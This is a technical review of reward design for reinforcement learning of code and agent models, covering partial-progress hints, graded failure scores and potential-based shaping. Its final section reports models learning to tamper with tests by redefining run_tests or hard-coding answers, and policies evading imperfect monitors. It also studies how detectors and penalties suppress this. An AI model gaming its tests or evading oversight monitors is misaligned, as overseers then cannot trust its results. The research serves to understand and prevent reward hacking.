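On SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with hidden tests, Li and Shi examined one natural hint, the share of initially failing tests that the agent's patch made pass. Of 48 issues that required changes to a single file, two-thirds had only one such test, so the share could only be 0 or 1 and added nothing to the outcome reward. The other third allowed partial scores, but a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero on all 156 of its attempts. Var(P) was therefore zero, and no choice of b could have produced an update.

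Mehta and colleagues found the opposite with a much larger model and many more tests per task. They tested Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark in which models add new features to existing codebases. The model failed 83 of them, but the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it defined two functions outside the object they belonged to but still passed 121 of 137 tests. A pass-or-fail reward would score that attempt the same as an empty file.

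Mehta and colleagues trained the model on tasks outside DeepSWE. The reward was the share of checks a patch passed, or zero if the patch broke existing behaviour. Both parts of this reward can distinguish between failed attempts. On DeepSWE, 16% of the untrained model's failures broke a test of existing behaviour, and the rest differed in how much of the new feature worked. Training raised the share of DeepSWE tasks solved from 31.0% to 43.4%. However, they did only one training run, so we can't compare it with a run that used a pass-or-fail reward to see how much the partial scores contributed.

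Partial success can therefore be absent for one model and routine for another. Li and Shi recommend checking for it before training by sampling a few groups from the untrained policy and computing Var(P). In their tests on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, Var(P) rose with the model's ability and was highest where full success was rare but partial success was reachable. They had less evidence that Var(P) predicts how much training helps, because most of their small training runs failed with either reward.

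### Training working habits without solving anything

Li and Shi also tried signals that don't depend on passing any tests. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-smith, a set of bugs in real code repositories. The model solved essentially none of the bugs, so the outcome reward alone gave it almost nothing to learn from. Li and Shi also rewarded it for running tests and for making an edit that a rule could verify, and penalized it for repeating a failed command or editing without testing.

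In two runs with only the outcome reward, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout. With the added signals, productive actions rose to 6.5 per attempt in one run and 11.4 in the other, and test executions reached 7.6 and 12.9. Repeated errors and untested edits fell towards zero, but the agent still solved nothing.

Part of the rise was to be expected, because the reward directly gave credit for running tests and making edits. Li and Shi regard the fall in repeated errors and untested edits as better evidence, because the credits did not cover those faults. But the penalties did, and an agent that runs tests more often will also tend to leave fewer edits untested. Still, the contrast with the outcome-only runs shows that signals about conduct can change a model's behaviour when test results can't. The runs combined credits with penalties, so they don't show which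 had more effect.

### When partial progress is reachable

Theorem proving is better suited to hints. Lean, a proof language, checks every step of a proof by computer and tracks how many goals remain. Li and Shi gave the model credit whenever that number fell, so a failed proof that went from three goals to one scored higher than a proof that stayed at three. They trained two models on algebra problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics, and counted the training iterations needed to reach 90% success.

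| Model | Training | Iterations to 90% success | Runs that became unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Progress hint | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 billion parameters | Outcome reward only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 30 billion parameters | Progress hint | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion parameters | Outcome reward only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 billion parameters | Outcome reward only, different optimiser | 19.2 | 0 of 5 |

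The averages leave out unstable runs, so the figure of 8.5 comes from only two runs. With the same optimiser, the stable runs all ended at full success with or without the hint. The hint therefore made training faster and more reliable but did not raise the final score. In an early experiment by Li and Shi with one run per method, the hint made training 2.4 times as fast. When they repeated it with identical settings, training was slower with the hint, so they report five runs per method.

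The second example is a chained file task with four stages. The agent lists, reads, writes and deletes files, runs tests and submits its work, and it succeeds only if it completes every stage. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model succeeded about 8% of the time. With the outcome reward alone, 65% of training iterations produced no update because every attempt failed and received the same reward. DAPO reduced the share of iterations without an update to 54% but had to generate 5.6 times as many attempts. The added signal reduced that share to 8% without extra sampling.

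That signal gave the agent credit for meeting an obligation, but also penalized it for overwriting a file it hadn't read or submitting an untested change. When Li and Shi removed the credits, the model wasted more iterations and reached a lower final success rate. So on this task, the penalties could not fully replace the credits, even with an outcome reward.

### A step the model never takes

Li and Shi built another file task to see what happens when the model never samples the behaviour it needs. The model can change a protected file only after reading an access-control file and asking for permission. If it skips either step, the system reports that the write succeeded but changes nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule.

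Every method that relied only on rewards ended with zero success. The outcome reward and DAPO produced no updates in any iteration. The progress signal produced updates in about a quarter of iterations, but the agent never sampled the necessary step, which was reading the file. These updates must therefore have come from differences in other behaviour, and they could not teach the agent that step.

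A penalty for writing without permission would probably not have helped. Every attempt that wrote to the file would have incurred it, so it would have pushed the policy towards doing nothing. Adding a single demonstration, generated automatically from the rules, to training did work, and the model then succeeded on every new instance in the test set.

### Grading failures by severity

A simple way to separate failed programs is by the stage at which they fail. A program may contain a syntax error, crash, or run to the end and give the wrong answer. *RLPF* and *SLAI T-Rex-V2* both rank failures this way. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* gives 1 for the correct answer, 0 for a program that returns a wrong number, −0.1 for an infeasible model or a reply with no usable code, and −0.15 for a syntax error or unfinished code. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives no negative rewards. A program gets 0 for a syntax error, 0.2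 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it runs without crashing, and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed.

Adding a constant to every reward can turn penalties into hints, or hints into penalties, without changing the group-relative advantages. The table lists each scale from the worst failure to the mildest, before any credit for passing tests.

| System | As published | Written as penalties | Written as hints |
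|---|---|---|---|
| *RLPF* | −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10 | −0.15, −0.10, −0.05, 0 | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 |
| *SLAI T-Rex-V2* | −0.15, −0.10, 0 | −0.15, −0.10, 0 | 0, 0.05, 0.15 |
| *SecureCodeRL* | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 |

The reward for a correct program has to move by the same amount. For example, a correct solver program in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* would get 1.15 on the hint scale. Training depends on the distance between the steps and how often the model's failures fall on different steps.

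*SLAI T-Rex-V2* compares this grading with a pass-or-fail reward on the hard benchmark of 93 problems. The full version also drops attempts that can't be scored fairly, such as those that hit the solver's time limit or the maximum answer length.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.88% | 46.24% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 25.54% | 47.31% |
| Graded failures | 34.40% | 49.46% |
| Graded failures, unjudged attempts dropped | 35.89% | 51.61% |

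Grading failed programs added almost nine points to Pass@1. The pass-or-fail version ended slightly below the starting model on that measure, so the grading seems to account for most of the gain here. The Pass@8 results are less impressive, since each of the last two steps in the table is a gain of only two problems.

The results for *RLPF* are less clear. Training with the full reward, which grades failures and also rewards speed, raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-32B solved correctly from 11.1% to 54.6%. Removing the failure grades but keeping the speed bonuses lowered the result to 39.5%, yet a plain pass-or-fail reward reached 50.0%. The model didn't need graded failures to learn to write correct programs, although they may have helped once speed was also part of the reward. Each figure comes from a single run. The starting model's pass rate may explain why the pass-or-fail reward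 worked so well. If every task had a pass rate of 11.1%, about six groups in ten would contain at least one success.

A third system grades code repairs on a scale that gives 0.5 to those that run but are incomplete. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports that when a pass-or-fail reward replaced this scale, the share of repairs that compiled fell from 87.75% to 84.25%. With pass-or-fail, 47.5% of repairs both compiled and were correct, compared with 48.0% for a graded version, so the middle grade had little effect on correctness.

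Failure grades also change the rewards in groups that already contain a success, where they may not be needed. *VeriGate* (2026) avoids this by scoring the individual steps of an answer only when every attempt has failed. It needs a learned model to score the steps, and its experiments cover only mathematics.

### When all the failures look the same

Grading failures can't help when every program fails in the same way. If all eight solver programs run but return a wrong number, each gets 0 and the update is again zero. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* tests two ways to learn from groups without a correct answer. Both start from the untrained model and keep the failure grades.

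The first, called Virtual Reward, replaces the group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.1. The three grades of failure then get advantages of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.25, so the update makes every program in the group less likely. Because this baseline doesn't change with the rewards, adding a constant to the scale would now change the training. The method is a form of negative-only training and had a similar weakness. Early progress was faster than with ordinary GRPO, but by the end the model's entropy had tripled and its answers were 2.3 times as long. Its best score on the validation problems was 47.18%, compared with 50.00% for ordinary GRPO.

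A related method by He and colleagues worked better in mathematics. It adds made-up rewards to a collapsed group when computing the mean and spread, but not when updating the model. If every real answer is wrong, the made-up rewards are slightly positive, which lifts the mean above zero and gives every real answer a negative advantage. Accuracy was four to six points higher than with GRPO. The method also reinforces answers in groups where all are correct, and it operates only when the collapse rate is above a threshold that changes during training. Either difference might explain the better result.

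The second method in *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, called Replay, replaces one failed program with a correct one stored from earlier. On a set of hard training problems, the model's own success rate late in training was 37.8%, compared with 4.4% under ordinary GRPO. Validation problems did not show the same improvement: Replay's best score was 49.72% and its final score was 42.66%, against 48.02% for ordinary GRPO. The starting model's score varied between 33.90% and 40.11% from run to run, so small differences mean little.

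A correct example therefore had very different effects in the two experiments. One demonstration was enough in Li and Shi's file task because every instance required the same missing step. But each optimisation problem needs its own formulation, so repeating a stored solution to one problem can teach the model to solve it without helping it solve others.

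## How do rewards for partial progress go wrong?

Rewards for partial progress can keep training going when every program fails, as they did in theorem proving. But they also reinforce programs that don't work. If an unfinished program gets nearly as much reward as a finished one, or if the model can collect the same partial reward repeatedly, it can learn behaviour that never completes the task.

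### How little is left to gain in 2048

In Hugging Face's 2048 tutorial, the reward for partial progress is log2(largest tile)/11, capped at 0.9. The divisor is 11 because 2048 is 2 to the power of 11, so each doubling of the largest tile adds about 0.09. A weak program that reaches only the 64 tile earns 0.55, while one that reaches 512 earns 0.82 and a win earns 1.

Merging tiles doesn't change their total value, which grows only by the small tile that appears after each move. Reaching 2048 therefore takes about four times as many moves as reaching 512. The program that stops at 512 gets 82% of the full reward for playing roughly the first quarter of the game, which is easier than the rest.

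GRPO compares programs within a group, so a small gap between the partial reward and the reward for winning is not always a problem. If seven programs reach 512 and one wins, the winner's advantage is +2.65, the same as if only winning earned a reward. The partial reward has more effect in a mixed group. The table shows a group of eight, including two broken programs that get the tutorial's penalty of −0.5.

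| Result | Programs | Reward | Advantage with the hint | Advantage if only winning pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 1 | 1.00 | +0.99 | +2.65 |
| Reaches 512 | 3 | 0.82 | +0.67 | −0.38 |
| Reaches 64 | 2 | 0.55 | +0.18 | −0.38 |
| Broken code | 2 | −0.50 | −1.68 | −0.38 |

With the hint, the three programs that reach 512 have a combined advantage of 2.00, twice the winner's. If those three are greedy and the winner plans ahead, the update favours the greedy strategy more than planning. Early in training, most groups have no winner. They would give no update without the hint, which favours whichever program got furthest. As the greedy strategy becomes more likely, the model samples planning even less often. The hint does lasting harm only if the greedy strategy doesn't lead to a better one.

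The tutorial's example training loop is even more lenient. When a program crashes or returns an invalid move, the loop plays "up" instead. It then scores the game by its largest tile without applying the −0.5 penalty, so a broken program can earn credit for progress.

### Paying for the share of tests passed

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with real programming tasks. They train models to improve a program over several turns. Before each revision, the model sees the problem, its earlier attempts and the result of one failing test. In preliminary experiments, a reward equal to the share of tests passed led models to keep producing partly correct programs, so Chen and colleagues replaced it with one that increases in steps.

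| Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 0.0 |
| None | −0.1 |

A program that passes 90% of its tests earns 0.9 under the original reward and can gain only 0.1 by fixing the rest, whereas under the stepped reward it earns 0.2 and can gain 0.8. An additional term rewards improvement by adding 0.1 times the increase over the best earlier attempt in the share of tests passed, so going from 50% to 90% adds 0.04. The total is capped at 1, which a correct and properly formatted program already earns, so the improvement term affects only programs that still fail.

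Chen and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the problem is unknown. The share of tests passed can still be a useful reward. Mehta and colleagues used a version of it to improve a model far larger than the 8-billion-parameter ones in *COBALT*.

The steps didn't stop models from fitting their programs to individual tests. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each problem, which made both tests wrong, and counted the turns in which a model changed its program to pass one of them. For Qwen3 8B, the count rose from 229 before reinforcement learning to 855 after. In 435 of those 855 turns, the model hard-coded the wrong answer. Adding examples with false tests to the training data reduced the count to 85, but the model then did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench.

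### Bonuses for good working habits

A 2026 student project at Stanford University shows a more complete failure, although in a very small system. The project trained a controller with 6,729 parameters to direct a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At each step, the controller received 30 numbers describing the state of a repair, such as the number of failing tests, and chose one of eight actions, including editing the program, writing a test, running the tests and stopping. An episode ended when the controller stopped or after 20 steps.

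The students compared three rewards, with five training runs each. The sparse reward was 1 if the model stopped with all visible tests passing. The cost-aware reward also subtracted a small amount at the end for the text generated and the tests run. The dense reward was the sparse reward plus eight terms meant to encourage careful checking.

| Event | Amount |
|---|---|
| A new test catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
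| Writing a new valid test | +0.05 |
| Each reduction of one in the number of failing tests | +0.05 |
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Stopping without testing | −0.05 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Writing redundant tests | −0.02 |

The next table gives the results on 29 held-out problems from HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks. The last two columns describe behaviour late in training.

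| Reward | Problems solved | Steps on which the controller stopped | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 73.6% | 15% | 6.4 |
| Cost-aware | 78.2% | 19% | 5.2 |
| Dense | 0.0% | 4% | 14.5 |

All five runs with the dense reward ended at zero. Four of them had first learned the task, solving 80% to 90% of a smaller sample after about nine of the 62 updates. The controller then shifted towards writing and running tests. It ran tests on 31% of its steps, compared with 8% under the cost-aware reward.

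The amounts in the table explain why stopping became less attractive. A new test that catches the bug can earn 0.15. Ten such tests would earn more than the 1 for a finished repair, even after deductions for repetition and redundancy, but only if the bug stayed in place. The controller would have earned the most reward by collecting bonuses first and then repairing the program just before the time limit, but it learned only to collect the bonuses.

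An earlier version rewarded every test run after an edit. The students closed that loophole by limiting the bonus to the first run, but the controller still collapsed. They didn't remove the eight reward terms one at a time, so any of them, or a combination, could have caused the collapse. One candidate is the −0.05 penalty for stopping without testing.

The other two results also provide little evidence about larger models. The sparse controller's choices stayed close to random, and the confidence interval for its score overlaps with the cost-aware controller's. The frozen model solved 79.3% of the problems when prompted once, with no controller.

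### When a failed program scores above average

A reward for partial progress can make failed programs more likely even when the model doesn't exploit it, because GRPO reinforces any program that scores above its group's average. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in a model that judges programs rather than writing them. Qwen3-8B saw a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. It received a reward of 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct solution higher, depending on the margin, −1 for a tie or a small error, and −2 for a large error.

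In one example, the model preferred the incorrect program and received a reward of −1. The mean reward in that attempt's group was −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125 before any division by the spread, and the update made the wrong verdict more likely. In one batch from early in training, 18% of all attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

The proposed repair sets a minimum for the baseline:

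baseline = max(c, group mean)

Here c is the lowest reward that counts as correct, which was 0 in this experiment. The baseline in the example becomes 0, and the wrong verdict gets −1. Once the group mean rises above c, the method is the same as GRPO, so correct answers are still scored relative to one another.

Garg and colleagues trained one model to judge programs and another to judge mathematical answers, then tested each on both tasks. The table gives average accuracy.

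| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0% | 47.2% |

The corrected baseline made the models slightly worse at the kind of judging they had trained on and slightly better at the other kind. These differences come from test sets of only 196 and 157 questions, so they give little reason to expect the correction to help a model write better programs.

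Giving the best failed attempt a positive advantage may even be useful. When every attempt fails, the CoRPO baseline makes every advantage negative. A fixed baseline in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* did the same, and it scored lower than ordinary GRPO.

The new baseline can't fix a badly scaled hint either. If c is 0.9 in the 2048 group above and we don't divide by the spread, the programs that reach 512 get −0.08 and those that reach 64 get −0.35. But the winner gets only +0.10, because the original reward for a win was so close to the reward for a good failure.

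### Paying for progress only when the program works

Designers can also withhold the hint until the final result is correct. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this with a reward for the reasoning that a model writes before its program. They trained a second model on pairs of better and worse reasoning, and it then scored each new piece of reasoning from 0 to 1. The total reward was

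R = format + outcome + outcome × reasoning score

The format term is 1 if the answer has the required layout, and the outcome is 1 if the program passes every test. Otherwise, each is 0. A program that fails any test therefore gets no reward for its reasoning, however convincing that reasoning looks.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% on a set of coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training without a score for its reasoning, and 58.5% after training with one. But when Fan and colleagues added this score to every program's reward, including failed programs, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. The model had learned to write reasoning that scored well without writing better programs. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed worked better than adding it, but not as well as counting it only for fully correct programs.

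*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but smaller effect in questions about long documents. Its partial reward was the share of key names from the documents that appeared in the answer. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.0 when only correct answers received this reward and 57.1 when every answer did. Giving it to every answer led to a higher total reward in training but fewer correct answers. That was still better than training without the partial reward, which gave an average of 53.7.

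This repair removes the hint when every program fails, which is often the case designers wanted it for. It does help when every program passes, because the reasoning scores still differ and so the group produces an update.

Fan and colleagues also combined their reasoning reward with graded penalties for failed programs: −0.3 for failing tests, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. On LiveCodeBench, the graded penalties alone reached 24.1%, the reasoning reward alone 25.3% and the combination 27.1%. On the hardest problems, however, the combination scored lowest of the three.

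### Hints that cancel out

Bonuses that a learner can collect repeatedly are an old problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a cyclist that must reach a goal and gets a bonus for keeping its balance. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best strategy may be to ride in circles. Similarly, a soccer robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball may keep touching it instead of scoring.

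Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a kind of hint that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can express how close the state is to success. A move from state s to state s′ then adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For simplicity, this example sets the discount factor γ to 1, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If the potential is −0.05 times the number of failing tests, fixing a test adds 0.05 and breaking it again subtracts 0.05, so repeating the cycle gains nothing. The Stanford project's dense reward gave a bonus for reducing the number of failing tests but no matching penalty for increasing it.

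Over an episode with H steps, the potentials in the middle cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_{H−1})] = Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) applies potential-based shaping to agents with a limited number of steps and sets the potential at the end of the episode to 0. The added rewards then total −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode starts. Every policy's expected total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that other added rewards can't guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment.

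For 2048, the potential could be log2(largest tile)/11. A game that ended at 512 would gain reward as its largest tile grew, then lose 0.82 at the end, so its total reward would be no higher than that of a game that ended at 64. The tutorial's reward has no such deduction, so the program keeps the 0.82.

Despite this guarantee, potential-based shaping can help only when the algorithm uses the rewards from individual steps, which can show which step made progress. Shaping changes every policy's total reward equally, so a greedy program that was a local optimum remains one. In GRPO with a single total reward per program, shaping has no effect, because every attempt in the group starts from the same state and receives the same added constant, which cancels when the attempts are compared.

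Even then, the result depends on the choice of potential. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) studied Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward for each action in each state. He proved that shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates. If those estimates are too low, the time taken to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Shaping may also bring little practical gain in complex systems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that it made a humanoid robot learn only marginally faster, although the shaped rewards were easier to tune.

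Bonuses for particular actions don't have that guarantee. Suppose submitting a program immediately is worth 1.00 on average, while running another check first is worth 0.95. A bonus of 0.10 for checking would reverse their order. Yi and Song prove that such reversals are possible, and reward their own controller only for the quality of the final result. Like the Stanford controller, it directs a frozen language model. It scored 10 points higher on coding tasks than the fixed procedure it replaced, but it learned from recorded episodes, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the Stanford controller.

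### Penalties can be badly aimed too

These failures come from which behavior the hints rewarded and by how much, not from their being positive. Subtracting 1 from the reward for every step in *COBALT* would turn the hints into penalties without changing GRPO's updates. A scale of only penalties can also give a failed program a positive advantage. For example, Fan and colleagues used a failure scale that gives −0.3 to a program that runs but fails its tests, which is above average in a group where most programs don't compile.

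The penalty for broken code in the 2048 tutorial has a similar side effect. It makes broken programs less likely, as intended, but it also makes the weakest working programs more likely and reduces the winner's advantage. If the two broken programs in the earlier group received 0 instead of −0.5, the programs that reached only 64 would have an advantage of −0.06 and the winner +1.21. The penalty lowers the group mean and widens the spread, so those advantages become +0.18 and +0.99.

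## Does penalising test tampering stop it?

Test results are an unreliable reward when a program can interfere with the tests. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model in a setting with this flaw and measured how well penalties stopped it from cheating. Their paper follows a smaller study from December 2025, in which they compared penalising the cheating programs with discarding them.

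### A flaw that pays for replacing the test

Both studies used Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, on medium and hard Python problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. A function called run_tests checked each program, but the trainer loaded it before the model's code, so a program could replace it by defining its own run_tests. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not this flaw. Passing earned a reward of 3.0, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5.

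The December study ran GRPO for 200 steps, three times per condition. Each step used 16 problems, with 16 programs for each. A program counted as tampering if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones. Some of the replacement test functions returned without checking anything, and others checked only the simple examples in the problem statement.

Before training, the model replaced the test function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. At 256 programs per step, that is about one program every four steps. But if one program in a group of 16 tampers successfully and the other 15 fail honestly, GRPO gives the tampering program an advantage of +3.87. In every run without an intervention, the model learned to tamper within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, 79% of answers exploited the flaw, and another 14% solved the problem but still replaced the test function. The final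 evaluation used other names for the test function, so the model had learned more than a single name. A model trained without the flaw tampered in about 0% of its answers.

Models may learn to exploit other flaws more slowly. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

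### Penalising and discarding with a perfect detector

The December study first used a perfect detector, which compared each program's result with the real tests. In one condition, the trainer subtracted 3.0 from the reward of every tampering program, which cancelled the reward for passing. In the other, it dropped those programs from their groups.

The model trained with the penalty tampered in about 0% of its answers, and the one trained with discarding did so in 0.9%. Both models solved more problems than the one trained without the flaw. The researchers had no firm explanation, though they suggested that some similar behaviour may go unnoticed even in ordinary training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which uses the same kind of coding environment, reports only "comparable performance" for its best interventions. With three runs per condition, the safer conclusion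 is that neither method harmed coding skill when the detector made no mistakes.

The difference between 0% and 0.9% is small, but discarding did much worse in longer training. Wong and colleagues ran ten repetitions of 400 steps each and counted a run as failed if tampering programs came to outnumber correct ones. Discarding failed in four of the ten, even though a perfect detector still removed every tampering program.

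### What discarding leaves behind

This happens because some programs replace the test function and also solve the problem. They pass the real tests, so the detector doesn't flag them and they earn the full reward. The update then makes everything in those programs more likely, including the replacement test. As the model writes replacement tests more often, more of them appear alongside wrong solutions.

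A hypothetical group of 16 programs shows how this bias arises. Eight replace the test function and eight leave it unchanged, and two programs in each set of eight solve the problem. All the replacement tests report success.

| Program | Number | Advantage, tampering penalised by 3.0 | Advantage, tampering discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the test, solves the problem | 2 | +1.73 | +1.22 |
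| Replaces the test, fails the problem | 6 | −0.58 | no update |
| Leaves the test, solves the problem | 2 | +1.73 | +1.22 |
| Leaves the test, fails the problem | 6 | −0.58 | −0.82 |

Replacing the test doesn't help solve the problem here, since two in eight attempts succeed with or without it. With the penalty, the advantages in each half sum to zero, so the update favours neither behaviour. With discarding, they sum to +2.45 in the half that replaces the test and −2.45 in the other half. Discarding removes only the first half's failures, which makes replacing the test appear to always succeed.

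In one of Wong and colleagues' failed training runs, programs that replaced the test function came to make up most of those left after discarding, although none of them met the definition of tampering. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend combining discarding with a more sensitive detector, which would also catch many of these borderline cases.

### Detectors that make mistakes

Outside an experiment, a trainer with a perfect detector could usually just fix the reward, so the December study tried weaker detectors. Two were simulated by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so that they were right 90% or 70% of the time. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The last was a judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each program and decided whether it cheated.

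Most runs ended either with almost no tampering or with tampering in 40% to 60% of answers. Including runs with the perfect detector, tampering rose above 20% in four of the fifteen runs with discarding and one of the fifteen with a penalty. That penalty run used the 90% detector, and the three penalty runs with that detector averaged 15% tampering.

Penalising the programs that the probe flagged kept the tampering rate at 0% in all three runs, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. Discarding those programs instead failed in one run. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the tampering programs, so penalising the programs it flagged gave some protection. Discarding them failed in two of three runs.

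The judge's main fault was that it also flagged many honest programs, and the model lost a good deal of coding skill whether the trainer discarded or penalised the flagged programs. Across all the detectors, accuracy correlated positively with coding skill, at 0.83 for discarding and 0.75 for penalties. Discarding an honest program loses a training example, and if the trainer discards many, the remaining programs have more influence on each update. Penalising an honest program does more direct harm, because the update makes its good code less likely. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with discarding scored 2.3 percentage points higher on coding than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3 points).

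Discarding flagged programs can also fail when the detector flags too many. In one run with the probe, the trainer eventually discarded more than half of all programs. Correct solutions were rare, so the few tampering programs the probe missed had some of the highest rewards among those that remained, and the model quickly learned to tamper.

The study also tested changing the prompt instead of the reward. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction during training to exploit flaws or just to pass the tests, and removes it afterwards, hoping the model will cheat only when asked. This gave partial protection at best, and the results varied widely between runs.

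Penalties looked less reliable in the follow-up. With ten runs per condition, most runs still ended in tampering when the penalty came from a probe or a judge. The standard probe in the follow-up was trained on general examples of deception, whereas the December probe was trained on examples of tampering by models trained in similar environments. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of this particular flaw, penalties based on it suppressed tampering again. Some policies also came to evade imperfect detectors during training.

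Accuracy measured before training was a poor guide to which judge would work. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, two much larger language models, correctly classified 85.7% and 85.2% of a set of labelled programs. But a model trained with penalties from Qwen3 235B solved 12.7% of the test problems, against 19.4% with GLM 5.1. Simulated detectors with random errors, which a model can't learn to exploit, also did at least as well as the standard probe and judge at similar or lower accuracy.

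### How large the penalty has to be

The failed run with the 90% detector shows that a penalty can be too small even if it cancels the whole reward for passing. A tampering program earns 0.5 for its format and 3.0 for passing. If the detector catches it, the penalty removes the 3.0 and leaves 0.5. If the detector misses it, the program keeps 3.5. On average, tampering earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

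An honest program that fails earns only 0.5, so when the model can't solve a problem, tampering earns more on average, even though the detector catches nine tampering programs in ten. In the failed run, a few tampering programs escaped detection around step 50 and earned more than the average program. By around step 100, about 20% of programs tampered with the tests, and their average reward had settled near the predicted 0.8.

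To find the penalty needed, let P be its size and d the share of tampering programs that the detector catches. Tampering then averages 3.5 − dP, which has to be lower than the 0.5 for an honest failure:

3.5 − dP < 0.5

P > 3.0 / d

With d = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 3.33. The 4.0 suggested in the December study would give a caught program −0.5 and bring the average reward for tampering down to −0.1. At 3.0, a caught program gets the same reward as an honest failure, so a group containing only these two outcomes gives no update. At 4.0, caught programs rank below honest failures, so the model can learn to avoid tampering even on problems it never solves.

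This calculation leaves out false alarms. The simulated 90% detector was also wrong about 10% of the honest programs, and each of those lost 3.0 as well. If f is the share of honest programs that the detector flags, an honest failure averages 0.5 − fP, and the condition becomes

P > 3.0 / (d − f)

For this detector, d − f is 0.8, so the penalty has to exceed 3.75. A penalty of 3.5 would satisfy the first condition but still fail, because the average reward would be 0.35 for tampering and 0.15 for honest failure. The suggested 4.0 is just large enough. The next table applies both conditions to detectors that are equally accurate on tampering and honest programs.

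| Detector accuracy | Minimum penalty, ignoring false alarms | Minimum penalty, counting false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| 70% | 4.29 | 7.50 |
| 50% | 6.00 | none is enough |

A detector that is right half the time flags tampering and honest programs equally often, so a larger penalty lowers the average reward of both by the same amount. A large penalty can make up for a detector that is somewhat more accurate, but it also punishes many honest programs. With the 70% detector and a penalty of 7.5, three in ten correct, honest programs would get −4.0, far less than the 0.5 that an honest program gets when it fails and goes unflagged.

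A penalty smaller than the 3.0 reward for passing can fail even if the detector catches all tampering. Wong and colleagues tested a penalty of 1.5 and found that it didn't reduce tampering at all. With that penalty, a program caught tampering still earns 2.0, compared with 0.5 for one that fails without tampering.

### When honest work pays better

The average reward for an honest attempt also depends on how often the model solves the problem. Tampering usually spreads at a point where the model solves about 35% of problems. Wong and colleagues estimate that, with the 90% detector and a penalty of 3.0, an honest attempt at that point earned about 1.25 on average: 0.5 for format, plus 0.35 × 3.0 for correct solutions, minus 0.1 × 3.0 for false alarms. Tampering averages 0.8, so honest attempts earn more on average.

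At a solve rate of s, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.2 + 3.0s, which exceeds the 0.8 earned by tampering only if s is above 20%. The untrained model solved the training problems in about 20% of its attempts, so the two strategies started out almost equal. The solve rate also varies between problems. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.35 on average and tampering still earns 0.8. This may be why a penalty of 3.0 worked in some runs with imperfect detectors and failed in others.

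Easier problems should therefore reduce tampering, and in the follow-up they did. Wong and colleagues compared the standard problems with an easier set of the same size, on which 49% of the untrained model's attempts succeeded. Without a detector, tampering took over in every run on the standard set but in only 60% of runs on the easier one, and it started about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay tampering.

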